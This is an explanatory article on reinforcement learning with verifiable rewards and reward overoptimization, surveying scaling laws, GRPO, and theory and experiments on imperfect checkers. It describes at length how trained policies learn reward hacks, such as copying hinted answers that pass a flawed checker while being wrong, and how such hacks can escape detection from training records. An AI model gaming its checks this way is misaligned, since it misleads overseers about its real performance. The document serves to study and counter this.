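# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and reward overoptimization

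## Exact checkers, learned reward models and the overoptimization curve

In the reinforcement learning stage of language model training, the model writes responses to prompts, a scorer gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people tend to prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scorer is a checker, a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, runs code against unit tests, or verifies a formal proof.

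Exact checkers and learned reward models both produce scores that stand in for what the designer wants. The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes, and the true reward measures what the designer wants by a better standard. When a policy trains long enough against a learned reward model, both rewards rise at first, then the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. This second phase is called overoptimization. Reward hacking is a broader term for any behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without doing the intended task.

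The curve matters to the argument about AI risk that failures which are only conceivable under weak optimization become the expected result under strong optimization. A search over a few options seldom finds one whose score is badly wrong, but a search that keeps the highest-scoring of very many options tends to select one whose score is too high. Marklund and colleagues gave a mathematical version of this argument in 2026. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes their result: in their model, an agent that pursues a consequentialist objective over a large space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability.

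Overoptimization is the best-measured case of this pattern in language models, and RLVR is the usual counterexample. Its advocates hold that a policy cannot fake a correct answer, so the true reward will not start to fall however strongly the policy is optimized. If they are right, the risk argument cannot rest only on the strength of the optimization and also needs a premise about how the score is produced.

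### Measuring the curve with a stand-in for people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the overoptimization curve at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human judgements to track the true reward would have been expensive, because they would have needed a great many at many points of training and for many reward models. They instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for validation. They then optimized policies from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked the gold score throughout.

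They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. For both, the authors plotted the gold score against KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from its starting point, and they wrote d for the square root of that divergence. For reinforcement learning the curve that fitted best was

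R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold score, α sets how steeply it climbs, and β sets how strongly it bends back. One value of α served for proxies of all sizes. β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so a larger reward model let the policy travel further before it got worse.

A single question from their experiments gives an idea of what goes wrong. To "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, a swirling cloud full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was 0.90 and its gold score −0.34. (The best of 30,000, about a pothole, did well on both scores. The clean curve appears only in averages over many questions.)

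The formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak is near d = 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106 nats, and the gain there is 3.1. The gain drops to 1.9 at twice that distance and to zero near d = 28, where the policy is no better than when training began. A smaller β moves the peak outward, to about d = 55 for β = 0.2 and about d = 8,100 for β = 0.1. As β approaches 0, the peak moves outward without limit.

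Treating an exact checker as the case β = 0 is only an illustration. Gao and colleagues fitted the form to the scores of learned reward models, which have no upper bound, and they note that it probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. A pass/fail reward cannot average more than 1, so accuracy on a set of problems cannot keep rising in proportion to d. Even with an exact checker, though, we cannot tell from a run of limited length whether the curve has a very distant peak or none.

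### Why a learned score turns, and why a checker might not

Gao and colleagues sorted the possible causes using a taxonomy of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for high noise, so the true score tends to be lower than the proxy score. If the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the true score rises by half a point on average for each point gained on the proxy. Noise of this kind opens a gap between the two curves but never makes the true score fall.

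They attributed the fall mainly to extrapolation. As the policy changes, its responses become less like the examples the reward model learned from. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model may keep favouring length well past the point where it helps. They interpreted β as mostly measuring this effect.

An answer matcher compares the final answer with the key in the same way however unusual the response is, so it doesn't have to extrapolate. This is the best theoretical reason to expect RLVR to behave differently from RL with a learned reward model. But Gao and colleagues also described a source of overoptimization that their set-up left out, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. An exact checker can remove all error relative to its own criterion and leave that mismatch unchanged. Gao and colleagues also said that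 their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and that their laws might not hold for models that could.

A KL penalty does not explain the difference either. RLVR recipes commonly include this penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a reference policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty acted like early stopping. The policy followed the same curve of gold score against distance from the reference policy, but stopped sooner. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

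Aouad and colleagues later studied the role of data by repeating the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found, and proved in a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further adds no gain and risks overoptimization. Increasing M from a thousand to a million doubles log M but raises the maximum gain by only about 41 percent. Aouad and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same inverted U in methods that optimize directly on preference data, without a separate reward model.

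That ceiling applies to a proxy trained once on a fixed set of comparisons. A checker can label every response the policy writes, so its supply of labels grows with training. Gao and colleagues calculated how much it should help to retrain the reward model k times during optimization. If α and β stay constant and distances add up, the gain increases by βd log k, which moves the peak k times further out. With the numbers above, four rounds would move it from about 10 to about 41. Gao and colleagues left the experiment to future work and expected the rule to fail for large k, so the calculation suggests the direction of the effect but is not a reliable estimate of its size.

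### The RLVR loop

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training, introduced the term RLVR. It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function.

1. A prompt comes from a dataset in which every problem has a reference, either an answer or a set of tests.
2. The policy writes one or more responses, called rollouts.
3. The checker scores each rollout. For a math problem it takes the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box, and compares it with the key. For a programming problem it compiles the code and runs it on test cases. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0.
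4. An algorithm updates the policy so that passing rollouts become more likely, usually with a KL penalty, and the loop starts again with the new policy.

*Tulu 3* applied this to math and to instructions that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method famous. The company trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after general pretraining, without first training it on human-written solutions. The model received one reward for a correct result and another, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the right tags. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose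 from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

The KL penalty in that run had a small weight of 0.001, and the team replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps. The penalty therefore kept the policy close to a recent version of itself. This matters for the comparison with RLHF because Gao and colleagues had measured distance from the starting policy, which could keep growing in this run.

The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. Write r for a rollout's reward. Its advantage is

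A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and the update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the incentive to change any rollout's probability far in one update.

If one rollout in a group of four passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If the checker accepted a wrong answer and rejected a right one, the advantages are the same, and the update reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as it would a correct one. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker error, that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. An accepted wrong response is a false positive, and a rejected correct response is a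 false negative. Youden's J, the share of correct responses accepted minus the share of wrong responses accepted, measures how much learning signal survives at given rates of both errors.

If all four rollouts pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes no learning signal. The same happens when all four fail. A pass/fail reward therefore stops training the policy on prompts it always passes. Under GRPO, a learned score can keep pushing the policy even when the differences between scores are meaningless. Suppose a reward model gives four nearly identical responses 0.901, 0.900, 0.900 and 0.900. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference, and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as for one pass and three failures. This contrast between the two kinds of reward is separate from how correct either one is. If a policy always passes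 a prompt because of a false positive, a pass/fail reward gives it no signal from that prompt to stop.

### What advocates of RLVR have claimed

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model of RLHF "just a vibe check" in a post excerpted on Simon Willison's blog. He wrote that the reward model represents what looks good to human raters, and that RLHF cannot run for long because "your model quickly learns to respond in ways that game the reward model". The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM capabilities* reports his comparison with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by winning games against itself. If AlphaGo had been trained with RLHF instead, people would have compared board positions, perhaps 100,000 times, and the program would have learned to reach positions that looked good to people.

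By December 2025, Karpathy thought the field had the kind of reward it had been missing. His review of the year, also excerpted by Willison (2025), described RLVR as "the de facto new major stage" of training. He wrote that it trains models against "objective (non-gameable) reward functions which allows for a lot longer optimization", and he attributed most of the year's progress to laboratories taking advantage of this with longer runs.

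DeepSeek's researchers kept neural reward models away from reasoning tasks because they had observed reward hacking of such models in large-scale training, and because retraining the models takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. The final DeepSeek-R1 did need a learned reward for general helpfulness and harmlessness, but the team used this preference reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, having found that more steps with it could lead to reward hacking. The gap between those 400 steps and the 10,400 steps of rule-based training is suggestive, but it reflects experienced engineers' judgement rather than a controlled test, since the two runs differed in their prompts, tasks and starting models.

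Others make stronger claims for exact checkers. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME is a training method by Cui and colleagues that derives rewards for single reasoning steps from a rule-based check of the final outcome. Gupta and Joshi report that the PRIME paper calls exact match unhackable. They also report that Srivastava and Aggarwal, in a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, present RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names the "absence of reward model error" as the key advantage of RLVR and describes only one remaining failure, a solution that passes the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak tests.

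In that exception, a response scores well without being good, which is also what goes wrong with a learned reward model. A deterministic scorer always gives the same response the same score, but it may still accept many bad responses, and the policy may find them. DeepSeek's team made a more careful claim, that a reward from a model becomes "more susceptible" to exploitation as training progresses than one from predefined rules. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, lists "a reliable verifier" among the conditions for success, along with hard questions and enough computing power.

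### Three meanings of "escape"

The claim that RLVR avoids overoptimization can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the true reward never turns down. It directly contradicts the curve that Gao and colleagues drew, and Karpathy's point about longer optimization depends on it. A fall in true accuracy while the checker's score holds or rises would refute the claim, but a plateau below the level that clean training reaches would not. A rising curve from a single run can't prove it, because the peak may lie beyond the end of the run. In the worked example, the peak is about 800 times further out with β at 0.1 than with β at 0.3, and the early part of the curve shows no sign of it.

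The word "unhackable" suggests a stricter claim, that proxy and true reward never diverge. This claim can fail even when the weaker one holds. Gupta and Joshi list a study by Zhang and colleagues in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. There was no downturn, but anyone using the training reward to measure progress would have been misled. This failure is more interesting for the risk argument, because a designer who cannot see the gap also cannot see when it starts to do damage.

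Training against an exact checker can raise accuracy while qualities the checker ignores get worse. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy rose steeply, but its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. The researchers suspect that the bilingual pretraining data caused the mixing. It could have arisen even if the reward did not favour it, because the accuracy reward did not penalize a muddled derivation that ended with the right number. For DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward for the share of words in the target language and accepted a slight loss of performance to make the text easier to follow.

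Whether that counts as overoptimization depends on what the true reward includes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did what its designer wanted if the goal was only correct answers, but its reward was incomplete from the start if the goal also included sound and readable reasoning. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about logic: when the intended reward includes valid reasoning, a correct answer that rests on flawed steps is a false positive, even if the answer matcher worked perfectly.

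Testing any of the three requires a measure other than the reward. The training curve plots the share of rollouts that the checker accepts, so it can look the same whether a policy is learning mathematics or learning to trigger false positives. Gao and colleagues' experiment included a second measure by design, the gold model. Studies of RLVR have to create one, for example by using a larger test suite or having people read the responses. For properties that the checker ignores, such as readability, researchers have to measure the property directly.

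The usual substitute is a benchmark of problems that the policy did not train on, but it is only a partial substitute. If the benchmark uses the same kind of checker, it shows whether the policy's success extends to new problems but repeats the checker's mistakes. How much this matters depends on the task. An AIME answer is a single number, which leaves an answer matcher little room for error, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero's climb to 77.9 percent is good evidence that it became better at producing correct answers to such problems. A coding benchmark whose tests cover too few cases provides much weaker evidence, because a program that exploits gaps in the tests during training can pass the benchmark in the same way.

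## What theory predicts when a pass/fail checker makes mistakes

A checker that accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones still gives the policy information. Whether accuracy keeps rising depends on whether the mistakes are random or repeated, which error rates alone do not show. Theory predicts that random mistakes, where the checker may accept a wrong answer once and reject it the next time, slow learning but do not change final accuracy. If the checker keeps making the same mistake about the same answer, theory predicts that accuracy will plateau and, under some conditions, fall.

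### Mistakes that change from one check to the next

Rad, Filom and colleagues analyse random mistakes in *Rate or Fate?* (2026). They divide the possible responses to a prompt into good and bad ones and track p, the probability that the policy writes a bad one. At every check, the checker accepts a good response with probability a and a bad one with probability b, regardless of earlier results for the same response. The difference a − b is called Youden's J.

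A good response earns an average reward of a and a bad one earns b, a difference of J = a − b. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which leaves this difference unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation σ, which makes it J/σ. For pass/fail rewards, σ = √(m(1 − m)), where m = a − Jp is the pass rate and p is the fraction of responses that are bad.

To see how this gap moves the policy, write the policy's preference for bad responses as a number z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average update to z is proportional to −p(1 − p)J/σ. The factor p(1 − p) appears because GRPO learns by comparing good responses with bad ones. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the same factor enters again:

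dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²

where t counts training steps and η is the learning rate.

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and accuracy tends to 100 percent. If J is zero, the policy drifts with no preferred direction. If J is negative, p rises towards 1 and accuracy falls towards zero. In this model, a checker that accepts 51 percent of good responses and 50 percent of bad ones would eventually train a perfect policy. When J is positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate". The exception is a prompt that the policy never answers correctly, because training then has no correct answer to reinforce.

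If a base policy is right 20 percent of the time, and a checker accepts 95 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, then J is 0.85, the pass rate is 0.27 and σ is about 0.44. Accuracy initially rises at 77 percent of the speed it would under a perfect checker. Solving the equation gives 99 percent accuracy at t = 39/η, compared with 23/η for the perfect checker, and 99.9 percent at about 276/η, compared with 66/η.

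Rad and colleagues suggest that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but their formulas for late training imply that the slowdown keeps growing. The share of wrong answers eventually shrinks like 1/t² if the checker accepts every correct answer, but only like 1/t if it rejects some of them. When the checker is perfect and the policy almost is, rewards hardly vary, so dividing by their standard deviation σ magnifies the penalty on a rare wrong answer. False negatives keep σ away from zero, which limits the magnification. In a run of realistic length, the slow approach to 100 percent could easily be mistaken for a plateau.

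The derivation also assumes small steps and very large groups. Small groups add random fluctuations around the predicted path, and GRPO's clipping rule has no effect to leading order. A KL penalty does change the final accuracy, because it pulls p back towards its starting value. Accuracy then settles between the starting level and 100 percent when J is positive, and below the starting level when J is negative.

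### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model from Alibaba, using 10,239 Python problems for training and 594 for validation. They treated the unit test results as the truth and flipped them at random, at rates they chose. They used eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. They ran every setting five times, with each run lasting 1,410 steps, or two passes over the data. The base model solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt.

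| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The collapse at J = −0.1 is also much larger than either gain at J = 0.3, even though −0.1 is only a third as far from zero. The authors suggest this is partly because the policy may write responses that exceed the length limit as it gets worse. The training software gives those responses a reward of zero even if they were on course to be correct, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

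The experiment provides less evidence about the accuracy that training eventually reaches. After 1,410 steps, accuracies at positive J still ranged from 14.6 to 20.8 percent, and the authors take no position on the eventual level. The curves could be converging slowly to the same accuracy or leveling off at different ones.

At equal J, false positives reduced accuracy more than false negatives did (14.6 percent accuracy against 16.0). The late-stage formulas of Rad and colleagues predict the reverse, because errors decline faster, as 1/t², when there are no false negatives, though the paper says the result supports them. The starting conditions explain the result better. At the base model's accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 when all the errors are false negatives and about 0.7 when all are false positives. With a checker that passes most wrong programs, a weak policy has a pass rate of 74 percent,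 and its few correct programs are hard to distinguish from the rest. The 1.4-point difference is about eight validation problems, so it is modest evidence for a general rule.

The random flips also match the theory's assumption exactly. The experiment therefore shows that the equation correctly predicts the direction of GRPO when errors are random, but not whether real checkers' errors are random.

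### Mistakes tied to particular answers

Most real checkers are deterministic. A test suite that overlooks a bug overlooks it every time the policy submits the same program. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result that covers this case. Suppose training finds the policy that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. For a response y with reward r(y), that policy is

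π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

With a pass/fail reward, this multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by e^(1/β), leaves rejected answers as they were, and rescales the total to 1. Li and colleagues call this a filter. It shifts probability from rejected answers to accepted ones but keeps the ratio between any two accepted answers the same, so the proportion of wrong answers among the accepted ones stays as it was in the starting policy.

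In the same example, for a single prompt with many possible responses, accepted correct answers start with a total probability of 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 and accepted wrong answers with 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. As β approaches zero, the filter leaves only accepted answers, and accuracy rises to a limit of 0.19/0.27, or about 70 percent.

| Factor on accepted answers | Pass rate | Accuracy | Share of wrong answers accepted | J |
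|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 27% | 20% | 10% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 79% | 56% | 53% | 0.47 |
| 100 | 97% | 69% | 92% | 0.08 |
| no limit | 100% | 70% | 100% | 0 |

Random and repeated mistakes have different effects because they give wrong answers different average rewards. If the checker errs at random each time it grades an answer, every wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.10 and every correct one 0.95, so enough samples will distinguish them. If it makes the same mistakes every time, a tenth of wrong answers, weighted by probability, always get 1 and the rest get 0. An accepted wrong answer then gets the same reward as a correct one, no matter how often the policy samples it.

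The choice of algorithm does not cause the difference. With average rewards of 0.95 and 0.10, the filter formula gives an accuracy that approaches 100 percent as β falls, in agreement with Rad and colleagues. At β = 0.2, accuracy is already 95 percent, compared with 69 percent for fixed mistakes.

The last column of the table connects the two theories. The checker stays the same, but the policy drops the wrong answers that the checker catches and keeps the ones that it misses, so J, measured on the policy's current answers, falls from 0.85 to 0. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to vary over time in principle, but their conclusion about the final accuracy depends on J staying positive, and training against fixed mistakes removes that condition. Someone who measured J on the base model's answers would get 0.85 and could wrongly expect the policy to approach perfect accuracy.

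On a single prompt, though, the filter never produces the downturn of the overoptimization curve. If J is positive for the starting policy, accuracy rises to its ceiling as β falls. With an imperfect checker, this model therefore supports the weakest claim made for RLVR, that the true reward does not turn down, but contradicts the claim that proxy and true reward never diverge.

The ceiling also depends on how the checker's mistakes are distributed across prompts, even if its overall false positive rate and J stay the same. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and an average of 10 percent of wrong ones, and the policy starts at 20 percent accuracy on every prompt. If the mistakes are spread evenly across prompts, the ceiling is 0.20/0.28, or 71 percent. If the checker instead accepts every answer on one prompt in ten and makes no mistakes on the rest, the policy stays at 20 percent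 on the first group and reaches 100 percent on the second, for an average of 92 percent.

### Why training departs from the filter

Actual training takes gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and may never reach the policy that the filter formula describes. The two can differ even on a single prompt. Li and colleagues show that under plain policy gradient, the odds between two accepted answers shift toward the more probable one, and the shift slows as the pass rate nears 1. If one correct answer held all of the 0.19 in the example, it would gain on an accepted wrong answer that held 0.08. If ten correct answers shared the 0.19 equally, each would hold only 0.019, and the wrong answer would gain on all of them.

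The other departure arises because a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes its answers to others. Suppose a wrong answer passes on some prompts and fails on others, and let V be the overall pass rate. Before any normalization, the answer's advantage is 1 − V where the checker accepts it and −V where the checker rejects it. Let u be the share of prompts where the checker accepts the answer, which Li and colleagues call the mistake's universality. If the policy is equally likely to write the answer on every prompt and the updates reinforce each other across prompts, training makes the answer more likely when u is greater than V and less likely when u is less than V.

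With 64 prompts, a wrong answer that passes on 48 of them has a universality of 0.75. Training favours it when the pass rate is 50 percent and suppresses it when the pass rate is 90 percent, so the same mistake can spread early and fade later. An answer that passes on every prompt is never suppressed in this way. If the policy is more likely to write the answer on some prompts than on others, those prompts count for more.

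Li and colleagues tested this in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. The prompts were the 64 multiplications of two digits from 2 to 9, and the responses were the 100 two-digit strings. The policy was a small transformer with 101,706 parameters. For each prompt, the checker accepted the correct product and exactly one wrong string. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string, while the false positive rate stayed at 1 in 99.

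The base model had an accuracy of 44.1 percent, and 12.8 percent of its accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted a different wrong string for each prompt, training cut that share to 2.5 percent and raised accuracy to 97.4 percent. The filter would have left the share at 12.8 percent. When the checker accepted the same wrong string for all 64 prompts, the share averaged 16.0 percent after training and accuracy averaged 84.0 percent. Across the ten runs in this condition, the share ranged from 2 to 56 percent, with a median of 11 percent.

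Those figures come from the smallest learning rate whose final reward was within 0.001 of the best, which a developer could pick without knowing the true answers. At three times that learning rate, the universal mistake took over in all ten runs. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose by an average of 60 percentage points, to more than 70 percent, while the checker's reward rounded to 1.000. GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt gave a similar rise of 66 points.

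In a control run, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the network, starting from the same weights, so that no update could carry over between prompts. The wrong share fell by 9 points even with the universal mistake, and accuracy reached 95.9 percent. This is strong evidence that sharing one network across prompts causes the effect in this setting.

A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the filter, which can help or hurt. It hurt when each prompt had its own wrong string, because sharing had been suppressing those mistakes. A penalty of β = 0.3 restored the base model's proportion of wrong answers and reduced accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

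Accuracy after training depends on which of the checker's mistakes are repaired, as well as how many. Starting from a base model with both sorts of mistake, the researchers compared two repairs that each removed 64 accepted wrong answers. Removing the universal string led to 98.7 percent accuracy, while removing the scattered wrong answers led to 90.9 percent. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The checker's reward stayed at 97.3 percent or above in every case, so the difference would not have been visible in the training curve or in a count of the remaining mistakes.

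The evidence is weaker for large models. In this experiment, a shared mistake is the same two-character string each time, and the researchers taught it to the model through supervised training before reinforcement learning began. A language model's shared mistakes are more likely to be habits, such as skipping edge cases. The direction of the effect also depended on the learning rate, since very large steps amplified even the scattered mistakes. Li and colleagues propose universality as a hypothesis for why earlier studies of language models disagree, but they have not measured it in a language model.

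### What a score between 0 and 1 rules out

Gao and colleagues used a taxonomy that divides Goodhart's law into four types. The regressional type comes from independent noise in the score. The random mistakes in Rad and colleagues' model are of this type, and they do little lasting harm because the checker redraws them each time. The extremal type is the failure of extrapolation that Gao and colleagues blamed for most of the fall in true reward. It can also occur when a checker applies one fixed rule. In the filter example, the rule never changed, yet the policy moved to answers on which passing carried no information.

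A causal effect occurs when the policy produces a sign of success without succeeding. For example, if an answer matcher accepts any response that contains the right number, a policy can pass by listing many numbers. An adversarial effect occurs when an agent with its own aims manipulates the measure, for instance by tampering with the tests. Making the score pass/fail does not by itself rule out any of these effects.

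In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. They found that, over the set of all policies that choose at random among responses, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem with a second exception for equivalent rewards, which covers a perfect checker.

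Accepting a single wrong answer makes a checker hackable. Suppose one policy writes the correct answer 60 percent of the time and a rejected answer otherwise, so its checker score and true reward are both 0.6. Another policy writes the correct answer half the time and the accepted wrong answer half the time, so its checker score is 1.0 but its true reward is 0.5. A false negative also makes a checker hackable, because a policy can raise its score by avoiding correct answers that the checker rejects.

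The definition is very strict, because a single such pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training never moves from the better policy to the worse. For example, the filter raises true accuracy throughout while maximizing a hackable reward. Skalse and colleagues also proved that useful unhackable proxies always exist for finite sets of policies, a theorem that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects by adding a technical condition. The theorem gives little reassurance about RLVR, because RLVR training adjusts probabilities continuously and so isn't limited to a finite set of policies.

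*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as hacking if it was optimized for the proxy and has a lower true reward than the base policy. A rise in correct answers from 20 to 70 percent would not count as hacking, even though the checker accepts all of the 30 percent that are wrong.

One danger, called catastrophic Goodhart, disappears when a reward cannot exceed 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can reach any average proxy reward while staying as close as we like to its starting point, with no improvement in true reward.

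A policy can greatly raise its average reward while staying close to the base policy if it occasionally writes a response that is extremely overrated. Suppose that some responses are overrated by a million points and that the base policy writes one with probability 10⁻¹². A policy that writes one with probability 1 in 10,000 gains 100 points on average, with a KL divergence of less than 0.002 nats. If rewards are between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain from the same divergence to about 0.03, so Kwa and colleagues list a bounded reward among the ways to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. The problem may also be uncommon in RLHF, since the open reward models they examined appeared to have light tails.

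However, their reassuring theorem does not apply to pass/fail checkers. It shows that true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, assuming that true reward has no upper bound and the error is independent of it. A pass/fail checker violates both assumptions. A false positive can only happen when the answer is wrong, so the error depends on the true reward.

Bounding the score doesn't make ordinary false positives hard to reach. In the worked example, a policy that writes only wrong answers that the checker accepts has a perfect score and an accuracy of zero. Its KL divergence from the base policy on that prompt is ln(1/0.08), or about 2.5 nats. The bound keeps a few rare responses with extreme scores from dominating the average, but a wrong answer that the base policy already writes fairly often can take over without an extreme score.

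### When accuracy falls, and what the training record can show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when a fixed checker produces a real downturn. They assume that it accepts every correct answer, and they call an accepted wrong answer a hack. Let A be the pass rate and h the share of accepted answers that are hacks, so that accuracy is A(1 − h). Accuracy falls when

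A · dh/dt > (1 − h) · dA/dt

When 90 percent of answers pass and 30 percent of those are hacks, each extra point of pass rate adds 0.7 points of accuracy, and each extra point in the share of hacks removes 0.9. As the pass rate approaches its maximum, it can add little more accuracy, so even a slow shift towards hacks can lower accuracy overall.

Under the filter, h stays constant, so this never happens. With gradient steps, Moya and colleagues find two effects on h. The first always favours hacks, because they contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers. The second can either favour hacks or work against them. It favours them if the change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones also makes hacks more likely than correct ones.

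They simulated a simple policy with three starting values of h. Accuracy rose throughout the run when h started at 10 percent and fell throughout when it started at 50 percent. At 30 percent, which is close to the worked example's 0.08/0.27, accuracy rose and then fell, so a pass/fail reward with no random noise produced the shape of the overoptimization curve. These were small artificial problems, so the starting values are not thresholds for language models.

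The researchers then ran GRPO on Qwen2-0.5B, a smaller relative of the model in the code experiment. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct responses, 30 percent hacks and 40 percent rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

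This is full overoptimization, with the proxy reward near its maximum and the true reward near zero. The experiment's design made this easy because the model had already learned the hack, and the same hack worked on every prompt. Li and colleagues' account predicts the most amplification under these conditions. The result shows that a deterministic pass/fail reward does not prevent collapse, but it does not show how often collapse happens in ordinary training.

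Moya and colleagues also argue that a developer cannot tell from the training record alone whether a checker is accepting hacks. The same checker could be used in two cases, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are hacks. It returns the same rewards in both, so training makes the same updates and produces the same record, including every response, probability and gradient. An alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off equally often in both cases. For the same reason, no method that uses only the record can guarantee to identify which accepted answers are wrong, or to make hacks rarer without also making correct answers rarer, even with more rewards from the same checker.

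These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every possible pattern of hidden mistakes, so some monitors may still work in practice. For example, someone who knows the task can read a program, see that it merely lists the expected outputs, and rule out that it is correct. That judgment uses knowledge from outside the checker, as the proofs require.

To supply such knowledge during training, the researchers checked whether some accepted responses were truly correct and used the results to push the policy away from hacks, in a direction chosen not to change how fast the pass rate grew. In the digit task, auditing every accepted response raised accuracy on test prompts to 97.2 percent, and auditing a random quarter of them gave 95.2 percent. The formal guarantee requires audits that cover every hack the policy might produce and a correction that stays strong enough throughout training.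 Auditing a random quarter was enough in this task, which had one dominant hack, but a policy with many rare hacks would be harder to correct from so few audits.

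## How accuracy grows with more training on math and code

In theory, accuracy under a pass/fail checker can rise, level off or fall, depending on the checker's mistakes and the details of training. But in the largest public experiments on math, accuracy in stable runs rises quickly, then more slowly, and does not fall. These runs are the strongest evidence that RLVR keeps working as training continues.

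### A curve that flattens

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how accuracy depends on the amount of reinforcement learning. They describe the pass rate R after an amount of computing C by

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

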